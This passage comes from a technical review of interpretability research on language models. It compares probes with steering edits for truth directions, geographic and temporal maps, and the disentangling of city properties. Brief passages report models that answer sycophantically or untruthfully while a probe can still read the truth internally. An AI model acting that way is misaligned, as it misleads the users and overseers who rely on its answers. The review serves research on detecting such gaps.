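| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.18 / 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

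A direction learned from cities changes answers about Spanish words, so it is not specific to geography. The edits are also made before the final token, so they can't directly promote the word "TRUE". They change answers in the intended direction in one task, but this doesn't show that a model that accepts "The city of Paris is in Germany" would answer other questions as if Paris were in Germany.

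The last two rows weaken the claim that the directions represent truth. Marks and Tegmark learned these directions from text that makes no factual claims and ends in either a very likely or an unlikely word. Probes trained on this text performed worse than chance on some of the true and false statements. Yet pushing along the mean difference had a large effect, and in the 13B model it was almost as good at making false statements look true as the direction learned from cities. Marks and Tegmark list this result as unexplained. In the Spanish statements, truth and likelihood are strongly correlated (0.95 in the 70B model). Repeating the edits on negated statements would help separate the two, because a true statement such as "Paris is not in Australia" often ends in an unlikely word.

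### Why the best probe can be a poor edit

In the 13B model, the two directions learned from cities classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the mean-difference direction changed the answers up to six times as much as the logistic regression direction did. To see how this can happen, suppose that truth $t$ moves an activation along $(1, 0)$, while an unrelated feature $f$, such as the topic, varies along $(1, 1)$. The activation is then $(t + f,\; f)$.

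The direction $(1, -1)$ is a perfect probe because it cancels the topic and measures exactly $t$. The mean difference, $(1, 0)$, measures $t + f$ and so makes mistakes. But to raise the perfect probe's reading by 1 by moving along its direction, researchers have to add $(0.5, -0.5)$, which raises $t$ by 1 and also lowers $f$ by 0.5. If a later layer uses only the first number, this edit produces half the change that a true statement would, while adding $(1, 0)$ produces the full change.

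Marks and Tegmark scaled each edit so that its own probe would read an average false statement as an average true one. For a probe with weights $w$ and a mean difference $\Delta\mu$, this gives the edit

$$\theta = \frac{w^\top \Delta\mu}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

which is shorter than $\Delta\mu$ unless the two directions are parallel. Some of the mean difference's advantage may therefore come from a larger push.

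Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, removed this advantage by comparing directions that disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. They tested a continuous range of directions between a probe and the mean difference:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary among statements with the same label. A small $\lambda$ corrects for this variation, as a good probe should, while a very large $\lambda$ leaves only the mean difference. In three chat models from different companies, steering along the best truthfulness probe changed the preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as steering along the mean difference did. So the gap is not just a matter of size, and a weak effect from steering along a probe's weights is poor evidence that a model does not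 use the information.

### How general are truth directions?

Recent studies have found many statements on which truth probes fail. They usually report the *AUROC*, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on new statements of this type. But on negated statements it had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. It probably detected whether the city and country belong together, and a match makes a negated statement false. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both types of statement.

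Probes did worse on counting. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Probes for one-step arithmetic also did much worse on sums with two or three steps. Even adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact changed the direction almost completely. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the model's answers, so these results show limits on what a single probe can detect.

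*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for correct answers mostly fail on new kinds of questions. It describes most pairs of probe directions as nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarities below 0.5. That is a loose threshold, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016. Two directions with a similarity of 0.4 would have a great deal in common.

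Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specific truth directions exist side by side. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but they were barely better than chance at detecting when the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user (AUROC about 0.55). A probe trained on all the types together worked on all of them. Transfer to these sycophantic answers was better in models that had only been pretrained (0.74 at the 70B size) than after chat training (0.62), so later training seems to separate sycophantic falsehoods from the other types.

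Ying and colleagues also steered the smaller Llama-3.1-8B while it answered factual questions. Directions specific to one type of truth raised the log odds of the right answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average (about 5 percent in the odds), and the general direction lowered them by 0.07 (about 7 percent). The researchers conclude that general directions may be useful for monitoring but not for steering. This is plausible, but because the effects are so small, comparing the learned directions with random ones would matter more than comparing them with each other. The general direction may also be another example of a direction that works well as a probe but poorly for changing the model's behavior.

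Other experiments found larger effects. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), results on 617 new questions improved by 9.1 percentage points when the push along a learned direction for correctness went from its strongest negative to its strongest positive value. Pushing along a random direction lowered them by 0.8 points. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering Gemma-3 along a truthful direction made its answers more accurate but did little to stop it changing them under user pressure. A separate direction reduced those changes with little effect on accuracy. Both results fit the view that a model has several representations related to truth, which control different parts of its behaviour.

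### Does one truth value affect another?

If a model uses a statement's truth value in reasoning, changing that value should affect how the model represents the truth of related statements. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, using a premise such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" and a conclusion about when its days are shortest. In Llama-2 13B, they shifted the model's representation of the premise towards "false" along a truth direction, then read the conclusion with a probe along the same direction. The probability of truth that the probe assigned fell by up to about ten percentage points for conclusions that the premise supports, and rose for conclusions that it contradicts.

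The opposite effects are hard to explain as damage from the edits or as the edits simply carrying over to later tokens, so they are evidence that the model uses the premise's position along this direction when it processes the conclusion. Although all the edits had the same length, the logistic regression direction again had a smaller effect than the mean-difference direction. But the experiment measured a probe's output rather than the model's answer. Unrelated premises also changed some probes' outputs about as much as relevant ones did, so these outputs reflect more than logical support.

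### Right inside, wrong in the answer

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report one of the largest gaps between the accuracy of a probe and that of the model's own answers. They tested chat models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 80 questions about imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, so the correct answer depends on the prompt rather than on a stored fact. A linear probe recovered the correct answer in at least 96.9 percent of cases. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right in only 35 to 52.5 percent, about what guessing would achieve.

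Ding and Zhang made three kinds of edit to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all in layer 27 at the last token of the prompt:

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase the main direction that separates a question from its reversed version | The difference between the two sets of predictions shrank by 96.3 percent (random direction: no reduction) |
| Change the value along that direction | Accuracy rose by at most 2.5 percentage points |
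| Replace the whole activation with one from a matched commonsense question | 24 of 42 wrong answers became right |

They conclude that the model partly uses the direction, although it doesn't act as a simple switch for the answer. Even this is doubtful, because the edits were made at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, which is either the last layer or the one before it. Replacing the whole activation there mostly copies the other question's answer. Erasing the main difference between two activations that late will also make the outputs more alike, whatever the direction represents.

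The probe result has a weakness too. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label the probe learned is partly tied to the question's format. They wrote controlled questions to separate the label from the format, and the probe still scored 100 percent on Qwen2.5-14B. But that model also answered every controlled question correctly, so the controls support the probe without reproducing the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's.

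The best evidence that the models have the information is that Qwen2.5-7B answered much more accurately when the question was changed. It was right 98.8 percent of the time when choosing between two arrows labelled A and B, one from cause to effect and one the other way, compared with 26.3 percent for the plain yes-or-no version. Choosing an arrow may be an easier task, but the model can clearly use the prompt's causal direction to produce some answers, so the probe is not merely detecting information the model doesn't use.

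*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Further training had led a model to answer untruthfully in every trial of one type, but a probe could still read the truth perfectly from the model. Steering along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any strength. The rate of truthful answers was zero before steering, so this test could only have detected an increase.

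For the causal questions, an edit in the middle layers would be more informative than one at the end. Researchers could replace the activations at the sentence "smoking prevents lung cancer" with those from a prompt that says "causes" instead, then ask both the yes-or-no question and the one with arrows. If only the choice of arrow changes, the model represents the causal direction but does not use it for the yes-or-no answer.

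## Properties that occur together in text

Many properties occur together in ordinary text, as truth and likelihood did in the statements about Spanish words. A city appears with its country, language, climate and neighbours, and a date appears with the writing style and level of technology of its time. If researchers find a direction for longitude by comparing eastern cities with western ones, the direction may also include differences in the cities' countries, languages, climates and neighbours.

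*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) finds such associations in *static word vectors*, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. In one set of these vectors, the names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of western places were closer to words for American universities. Some words correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of them is a coordinate.

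### Maps from word counts

These associations are the basis of an argument against reading too much into the maps that probes find:

1. Texts tend to mention nearby places together, and the same goes for nearby times.
2. Training a model to predict words turns these regularities into map-like geometry.
3. A model would therefore have this geometry whether or not it computes with a map, so the geometry alone doesn't show that it does.

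The evidence about nearby places predates large language models. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, used the text of three American newspapers to map 50 large US cities. For each newspaper, they counted the words in each paragraph, compressed the counts into 300 numbers per word, and arranged the cities on a plane so that those with similar numbers lay close together. For the *Wall Street Journal*, one axis correlated with longitude at 0.61 and the other with latitude at 0.32. For the other two newspapers, the correlations were about 0.3 for longitude and 0.4 for latitude.

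News reports often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might look similar only because "Tennessee" follows both. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore also counted how often the cities' names appear within a few words of each other in a trillion words of text, and found correlations of 0.36 and 0.32. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a map from its mirror image. A probe doesn't have this problem, because its training labels specify which way is north. Gatti et al. (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, make the same point about orientation and argue that forming a geographical map doesn't strictly require spatial computation.

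### How counts become circles and maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove how this can happen in static word vectors. Let $P_{ij}$ be how often words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ how often word $i$ occurs at all. They define

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

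which is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. With enough dimensions, and under a mild mathematical condition, training gives the words vectors whose dot products equal $M_{ij}$.

The main assumption is a symmetry in which $M_{ij}$, for words on a common scale, depends only on the distance between them, so January is related to March as June is to August. Suppose each season's name appears near itself three times as often as chance predicts, near the adjacent seasons as often as chance predicts, and near the opposite season a third as often as chance predicts. The values of $M$ are then 1, 0 and −1. Winter at $(1, 0)$, spring at $(0, 1)$, summer at $(-1, 0)$ and autumn at $(0, -1)$ have exactly these dot products. The seasons therefore lie on a circle in the right order, although training used only counts of word pairs.

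For $n$ words evenly spaced around a loop, the general result is

$$w(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}\,\left[\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos k_1x,\; \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin k_1x,\; \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos k_2x,\; \dots\right]$$

where $x$ is a word's position, each $k$ is a frequency, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly $M$ varies at that frequency. If words occur together less and less often as the distance between them grows, the slowest waves are the strongest, and the first two components form a circle. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open, rippled curve. For places, the components are slow waves across the map, which a linear probe can combine into approximate coordinates. On an idealised grid, the probe's squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/r$ for a timeline and $1/\sqrt{r}$ for a map, where $r$ is the number of components it uses.

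Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes for months, years and US states in vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. The match was imperfect. The world wars put kinks in the curve of years from Wikipedia. Gemma's strongest component for the states separated two-token names, such as "West Virginia", from the rest, so the researchers left it out.

They then set the co-occurrence count for every pair of months to its chance level and recomputed the vectors, using 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because other words carry the same information. For instance, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The circle also formed when the vocabulary contained only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, but not when the number words from "one" to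 "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words.

The proof explains why the circle is so robust. The seasonal pattern in $M$ gets stronger as more words vary with the time of year, while the part that the researchers erased always has 12 × 12 entries. With enough seasonal words, erasing that part has little effect on the circle.

This robustness makes it harder to edit a single property. If words such as "skiing" and "beach" help to put the months in order, pushing a representation from January towards July may also push it towards summer weather. The same explanation is less certain for language models, because the proof covers only static vectors and Karkada and colleagues altered the counts only for those. Training a language model on text without the month pairs would show whether its circle of months is equally robust.

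### How much of a model's map word vectors reproduce

Barenholtz repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's probing experiments with static vectors in place of a language model's activations. The simplest version averages the vectors of the words in a place's name. Another uses a vector for each Wikipedia article, based on the text around links to the article and on its links with other articles. The table compares them on the same 5,984 held-out places.

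| What the probe reads | $R^2$, latitude | $R^2$, longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

For the death years of historical figures, the article vectors almost matched Llama-2 7B (0.80 against 0.82). The comparison somewhat favours the vectors, because each is already assigned to the right person or place, whereas Llama has to resolve which one a name refers to.

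Barenholtz concludes that Llama's advantage comes mostly from putting places in the right country. Differences between countries account for 96 to 97 percent of the variance in the coordinates, so the objection about country labels applies here too. Within countries, the probe's predictions for Llama correlated at only 0.35 with latitude and 0.23 with longitude.

Another result from the study gives more support to the idea of a finer map. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama's activations that a place's country could predict, then trained a new probe on what was left. Its correlations within countries were 0.55 and 0.53, much higher than before. Also removing what static vectors could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. An ordinary probe therefore understates how much information Llama's activations contain about where a place is within its country, and static vectors account for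 only a small part of this information. More detailed word statistics might still explain the rest.

### Why the origin doesn't settle the question

A model may use a representation that comes entirely from word statistics. Othello-GPT learned about the board only from sequences of moves, yet edits to its internal board changed its predicted moves as the rules require. The circle of months may come from word counts, but edits that moved a month around it changed the answers of Mistral and Llama. Karkada and colleagues also say that models exploit such geometry in their computations. The word-statistics argument therefore removes one reason to believe that a model computes with a map, but it isn't evidence against the claim.

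A second reply is that if editing a representation changes the model's output in the intended way, this is evidence that the model uses the representation, wherever it came from. Barenholtz accepts that comparisons with word vectors can't address causal evidence. But when properties occur together in text, the edit may have changed more than one of them.

### Four cities and two languages

Suppose a country has four cities. People speak French in the two western ones and German in the two eastern ones. A model's activation for each city has two numbers, the city's position in degrees east of the 10° meridian and a language score of −3 for French or 3 for German.

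| City | Longitude | Language | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4° E | French | (−6, −3) |
| B | 8° E | French | (−2, −3) |
| C | 12° E | German | (2, 3) |
| D | 16° E | German | (6, 3) |

The average for the eastern cities minus the average for the western ones is $(8, 6)$. Adding this to city A gives $(2, 3)$, which is city C's activation. The edit has moved the city 8 degrees east and also changed its language.

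Two models with these same activations can use them differently. When asked whether a city lies east or west of the 10° meridian, one model uses the sign of the first number, which encodes longitude, and the other uses the sign of the second, which encodes language. Both use the second number to name a city's language.

| Edit to city A | Activation | Longitude model | Language model | Language named by both |
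|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−6, −3) | west | west | French |
| Add (8, 6) | (2, 3) | east | east | German |
| Add (8, 0) | (2, −3) | east | west | French |
| Add (0, 6) | (−6, 3) | west | east | German |

The example supports the reply about origin, because word statistics could have produced these activations in either model, yet the longitude model does use longitude. The example also shows the limit of the reply about directed change. Adding $(8, 6)$ moves both models' answers from west to east, so this result can't show which property a model uses. Only edits that change one number at a time distinguish the two models.

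A change in the language answer isn't always an unwanted side effect. A third model might work out a city's language from its longitude, so adding $(8, 0)$ would change its answer from French to German.

Standard ways of finding a direction can mix the two properties in the same way. Ridge regression on these four cities with a penalty of $\lambda = 20$ gives weights of 0.66 and 0.29. This probe has an $R^2$ of 0.97 for longitude, but moving along its direction also moves the language towards German. Modell's Manifold Probe explicitly assumes that the target property is independent of everything else in the text. For longitude in this example, its formula for the steering direction gives a multiple of $(5, 3)$.

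### Matched pairs and invented places

The safest way to find a direction for longitude is to compare places that differ in little else. Cities A and B share a language, so the difference between them, $(4, 0)$, contains only longitude. Brest and Strasbourg would be a real pair, since both are in France and lie about 12 degrees of longitude apart.

Comparing cities within a country uses only the 3 to 4 percent of the variance in coordinates that country membership doesn't explain. Cities also can't be matched on everything. Brest and Strasbourg, for example, still differ in climate. Barenholtz proposes also testing items whose location or date differs from what their names and associated words suggest. Cayenne would be a good choice because it is in South America but people there speak French and pay in euros. However, there are few such places.

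Researchers can avoid this shortage by writing a prompt about invented towns and choosing each town's longitude and language at random, so that neither predicts the other. However, the model then gets both facts from the prompt. Like Tehenan and colleagues' test with household objects, such a test shows how the model handles a described layout, but it may show little about the map of the real world stored in the model's weights.

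Using names from published fiction doesn't solve the problem, because fictional places have word statistics too. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) estimated locations in Tolkien's Middle-earth from word frequencies. These estimates predicted people's own location estimates better when people relied on text than when they relied on a map.

### Scoring the unwanted changes

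Another remedy is to accept an imperfect direction and measure what else it changes. The birth-year edits that also moved answers about latitude show why this is necessary, since questions about birth years alone would never have revealed it. *RAVEL* makes this check routine for six properties of 3,552 cities: country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent. It combines two scores:

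$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac12\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

These are the two rates in the earlier table of city swaps. *Cause* is how often the target property changed, and *Iso* (isolation) is how often other answers stayed correct. The table gives Llama-2 7B's average scores across five kinds of entity, including cities, verbs and Nobel laureates, using entities that were not in the training data.

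| What the researchers swapped | Disentangle score |
|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 48.6% |
| Subspace trained to change the target | 56.5% |
| Subspace trained to change the target and preserve the rest | 60.1% |

An edit that did nothing would score about 50 percent, because it would fail almost every test of the target property and pass every test of the other properties. The sparse autoencoder's 48.6 percent is no better than leaving the model alone, and the best method scores only about 10 points above that 50 percent baseline. The separate *Cause* and *Iso* scores are more informative than their average.

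Some properties were harder to separate than others. Swapping the subspace trained only to change the continent also changed the time zone in 62 percent of cases. Even the best method could not fully separate country from language, though it could separate language from continent. The same pairs were hard to separate with all five supervised methods in the study, which suggests the difficulty comes from the model rather than the methods.

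The *Iso* score also depends on a judgement about which changes are unwanted. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which uses the benchmark to test a new sparse autoencoder, gives the example of an edit that moves Paris from France to Japan. If the model then gives "Japanese" as the city's language, the answer counts as wrong.

Separating a property from others that occur with it can also remove information about that property. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, used the best method from the table to isolate language in Llama-3.1 8B. On held-out cities, swaps gave the expected answers only 14.3 percent of the time. They then searched for groups of cities within which swaps did work, and found two, one mostly English-speaking and the other mostly Spanish-speaking. Within each group, swaps worked about 98 percent of the time. They conclude that the training isolated language only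 by losing most of the information about it.

The 98 percent is even weaker evidence than it appears, because an edit that did nothing would pass on a swap between two English-speaking cities, where the answer should stay "English". To show that a subspace controls a city's language, researchers need to score swaps between cities whose languages differ.

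## What should follow from an edit when no simulator exists

The rules of Othello determine what else should change when an edit alters the board, but no such rules exist for an edit that changes where a model places a real city. Even if the edit changes only the city's location, researchers have to choose which answers to treat as correct, and their choice can decide whether the edit counts as a success.

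### Moving Paris to Rome's coordinates

Suppose an edit gives Paris the coordinates of Rome, about 42° north and 12.5° east. The model should then give the distance from Paris to Berlin as about 1,180 kilometres instead of 880, because distance depends only on where the two cities are. Its answer for the time zone in Paris should stay the same, since France and Italy share one, so asking about it can't show that the edit worked.

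The edit's effect on language is less clear. If Paris is further south-east but remains the French capital, its people still speak French. If the borders stay where they are, Paris is in Italy and its people speak Italian. The table scores three possible sets of answers by three standards.

| Answers after the edit | Only the coordinates may change | Distances must change too | Country and language must change as well |
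|---|---|---|---|
| 42° N, 880 km, France, French | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 42° N, 1,180 km, France, French | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 42° N, 1,180 km, Italy, Italian | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Each set of answers is perfect by one standard and wrong by the other two.

Published benchmarks disagree in the same way about what else an edit should change. In *RAVEL*, an edit that moves Paris to Japan should leave its language as French, and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies the same standard. *MIB* treats country, continent and language as separate variables, so changing a city's country should leave its continent unchanged, even though the country normally determines the continent. But according to *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, moving Rome from Italy to France should also change the language spoken in Rome.

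Neither side is mistaken, because *RAVEL* tests whether a method can separate two properties, while the ripple benchmark tests whether an edited model is consistent. To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers need to know what the model computes from it. If a model works out a city's language from its country, even a precise edit to the country will also change the language, which lowers the edit's score on *RAVEL*.

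Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that the right consequences of an edit are often impossible to specify. For example, if Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. To get exact answers, they generated sentences from a database of facts and trained a transformer on them. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to calculate how probable each related fact should be after any edit. The edited transformer's probabilities consistently differed from the Bayesian model's. This method requires a model trained from scratch on artificial text.

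### Whose map should the answers match?

The philosopher Iwan Williams proposes a different standard in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* He argues that a match between a model's activations and real geography counts as a representation only if it helps the model succeed at the task set by its training. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting a probable next token, whether or not the resulting text is true. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków while most people still wrote "Warsaw", a pretrained model that answered "Warsaw" would still succeed at its task. Truth is a fair standard only for models given further training that rewards true answers.

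On this view, Chen and colleagues should have scored GPT-Neo's answers about cities by their probability in text, not by the true country. Williams also asks for a competing edit that moves the activations closer to word statistics instead of real geography. Word statistics and geography can differ, for example if "Australia" appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". The edit that improves the model's predictions more would show which structure the model relies on.

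This standard works for edits that make an accurate map sharper or blurrier, because we can find the probable answers in ordinary text. It doesn't work for an edit that moves Paris to Rome's coordinates, because no body of text describes that world and shows which answers would be probable in it. We also can't judge the answers by whether they are true, since the edit deliberately puts Paris in the wrong place.

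Researchers could instead compare the answers with the model's own map. Williams doesn't propose this, but Hase, Hofweber and colleagues give a reason for it when they point out that the right conclusion from a new fact depends on what the model already believes. Suppose a model wrongly places Rome at 45° north, and an edit gives Paris the position the model stores for Rome. If the model then says Paris is north of Marseille, which lies at 43.3°, its answer follows from its own map, even though it is wrong on the true one.

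Researchers could fit the model's map to the results afterwards. If the model had answered "south", they could have concluded that it places Rome at 42°. The more they can adjust, the worse this problem is. If they ask whether Paris lies north or south of each of ten landmarks, there are 1,024 possible patterns of answers.

| What researchers choose after seeing the answers | Patterns that fit a map |
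|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| The new latitude of Paris | 11 |
| The latitudes of Paris and all ten landmarks | 1,024 |

The result by Sutter and colleagues mentioned at the start, from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), is a general version of this problem.

Researchers can solve this by recording the model's map before the edit. They can ask the unedited model how far Rome is from Berlin and whether Rome is north of each landmark, then use the answers as predictions for Paris after the edit. Once the predictions are fixed, the model's own map is a better standard than the true one, because the model's ignorance of geography doesn't count as a failed edit.

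Questions about language have no such agreed prediction. Researchers could state the move in a prompt and compare the model's answers with those it gives after the edit. The ripple benchmark offers some support for this approach, since stating a new fact in the prompt gave better results there than changing the weights. But a prompt can influence every later computation, while an edit changes one representation, so a difference between the two answers would not show that the model doesn't use its map.

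### When an edit changes nothing

There are four common explanations for a failed edit, and each has its own check.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong token or layer | Swap the whole activation at the same place | The answer stays the same |
| Edit too weak | Push further, within the range of real examples | The answer starts to change |
| Second copy elsewhere | Edit several tokens and layers together | Only the combined edit changes the answer |
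| Model doesn't use the quantity | Read the quantity in later layers | The new value is still there, but the answer stays the same |

Swapping the whole activation may also fail because the model stores a second copy of the information elsewhere, so researchers need to test editing both places at once. The choice of layer can make a large difference. In *RAVEL*, subspaces found in the earliest layers of Llama-2 7B did not work on new cities. When the edit targeted a city's country, the share of answers about its other properties that stayed correct rose from about 50 percent at layer 8 to about 80 percent at layer 16. *RAVEL* edits only the last token of a name and encourages researchers to try other places.

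Researchers need to rule out the other explanations before they can reasonably conclude that the model doesn't use the quantity. Even then, the conclusion covers only the questions they asked the model. For example, a model might ignore longitude when it names a city's country but use it to compare two cities.

### When an edit works for the wrong reason

An edit can also produce the predicted answer through a part of the network that the model never uses on ordinary text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls this a *hidden pathway*. A small example, based on the illusion that Makelov and colleagues demonstrated, shows how this can happen.

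Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for eastern cities and −1 for western ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every real city, but later layers would answer "east" if it rose above 0.5. A western city is therefore at $(-1, 0)$ and an eastern one at $(1, 0)$. Researchers now swap only the part of the activation that lies along the direction $(1, 1)$:

$$(-1, 0) + \frac{(2, 0)\cdot(1, 1)}{2}\,(1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

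The model answers "east", as the researchers predicted, although it never uses the second number for a real city. Swapping the whole activation would give $(1, 0)$ and leave the answer unchanged. The misleading edit is shorter than the full swap, so measuring its length would not reveal the problem.

Tanyel and Ayvaz point to the same pattern in Makelov and colleagues' results on a task where GPT-2 chooses between two names. Editing one misleading direction in an MLP cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent, but replacing the MLP's whole output did not reduce it.

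In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four pretrained models to measure how well researchers can detect such pathways. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active after an edit. Liu and Chen switched them off to see which successful edits depended on them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". When they ran distributed alignment search on this task in models with the easier-to-detect pathways, 81 to 100 percent of its successful edits relied mainly on those pathways. A method that learns where to edit can therefore succeed through a pathway that the unedited model doesn't use.

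On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far an edited activation is from ordinary ones did worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. A better test is to record the normal range of each later neuron, then repeat the edited run while holding each one within its range. If the new answer disappears, the edit probably depended on abnormal activity. This test scored 0.82 or more when individual neurons left their normal ranges. When only the combination of their values was abnormal, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

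In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits showed this kind of dependence. The figure was about 30 percent for one grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, but there Liu and Chen had deliberately barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the information. Hidden pathways are therefore probably rare in ordinary edits, although the test could have missed some. Checking for them is most important when the edit is learned.

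### Templates, text games and stories

One way to get known answers is to write stories from templates, because researchers who write every move know where each object is. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) uses short texts about someone tidying a room. In one, Sophia puts a key into a basket, notices a photo there, then moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag.

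The test compared the probabilities of continuations in which the character later picks up the object from the right or the wrong place. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, gave the right continuation the higher probability in 53.5 percent of cases, and the largest, with 12 billion, did so in 89.6 percent. People chose correctly 79.3 percent of the time, a level Pythia had already reached at 410 million parameters. Replacing the objects with invented words or unlikely things, such as a volcano, changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models were not just relying on which objects belong in which containers.

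This is more natural than a list of boxes, but it still uses only 12 ordinary objects and 4 locations. In the example stories, as in the box task, a model can look up the answer in the last sentence that places the object. In the examples for the two simplest levels, the correct continuation also repeats more of the places already mentioned, which could make it more probable even if the model tracked nothing. Most importantly, the study measures only behaviour, and Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that it can't identify how the models find their answers.

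Text games also provide known states. In ALFWorld, a program records the location of each object in a simulated house, while a language model reads descriptions and types actions. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, trained Llama-2 7B to play ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a similar game about school science. They labelled each step by the average reward the model went on to earn, then trained probes to separate successful steps from failing ones. Pushing the activations towards success at the third step only raised accuracy in ScienceWorld by 1.1 percent.

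This direction represents how well the task is going, not where objects are. To test a world representation, researchers would have to change a tomato's location in that representation, for example from the refrigerator to the microwave, and check whether the model opens the microwave next. They would also have to edit facts that the model has read in the text, because the program's record may include facts that the model hasn't seen. Kaur and colleagues describe an agent that looked for a roll of paper in a drawer that didn't exist, even though the program's record was correct.

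Free stories use the most natural language, but it is least certain what should follow from an edit to them. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, looked for sparse autoencoder features that are more active in texts with more characters, events and description of a world. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing these features lowered ratings of the model's stories by 1.03 to 1.53 points on a five-point scale, compared with at most 0.11 for random sets of the same size. Removing them also reduced accuracy at choosing endings for English stories by 6.4 percentage points more than random removal did.

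The features clearly matter for storytelling, but removing them doesn't change any fact in a story. Without the features most closely linked to characters, Llama gave general repair advice when asked for a story about repairing a bicycle. Removing the features assigned to world-building lowered the world-building score by only 0.44 points, while removing those for characters lowered it by 1.57, so even the damage was not specific to the described world.

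### A test on natural text

A better test could use real passages in which changing one word changes the situation. The following invented passage shows the idea:

"Marta slid the letter into her desk. She thought about the letter all the way downstairs, said goodnight to her brother and left for the station."

In a second version, "coat" replaces "desk". Nothing else in the text changes, but the letter now travels with Marta.

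| Question | Desk version | Coat version |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the letter? | desk | coat |
| Is the letter still in the house? | yes | no |
| Could Marta read it on the train? | no | yes |
| Who did she say goodnight to? | her brother | her brother |

The unedited model's answers to the second version replace the simulator's predictions. Two of the questions have answers that aren't places, so an edit that only makes the word "coat" more likely can't make the model answer them correctly.

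Researchers could collect 400 such passages from novels and news reports published after the model's training data ended. Several readers would answer the questions for both versions, and the researchers would keep only the passages on which the readers agreed and the model answered correctly. They should report how many passages this removes, since keeping only a few would limit the result to easy texts. They would use half of the remaining passages to find a subspace for location, a quarter to choose the layers and the size of the subspace, and the last quarter for the final test.

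The experiment needs four edits, all made after the word "desk" and before any question:

1. Replace the whole activations at every later token of the passage with those from the coat version.
2. Replace only the location subspace at the same tokens.
3. Make a change of the same length in a random subspace.
4. Swap the location subspace with one from a version that says "bureau" instead of "desk", which leaves the situation the same.

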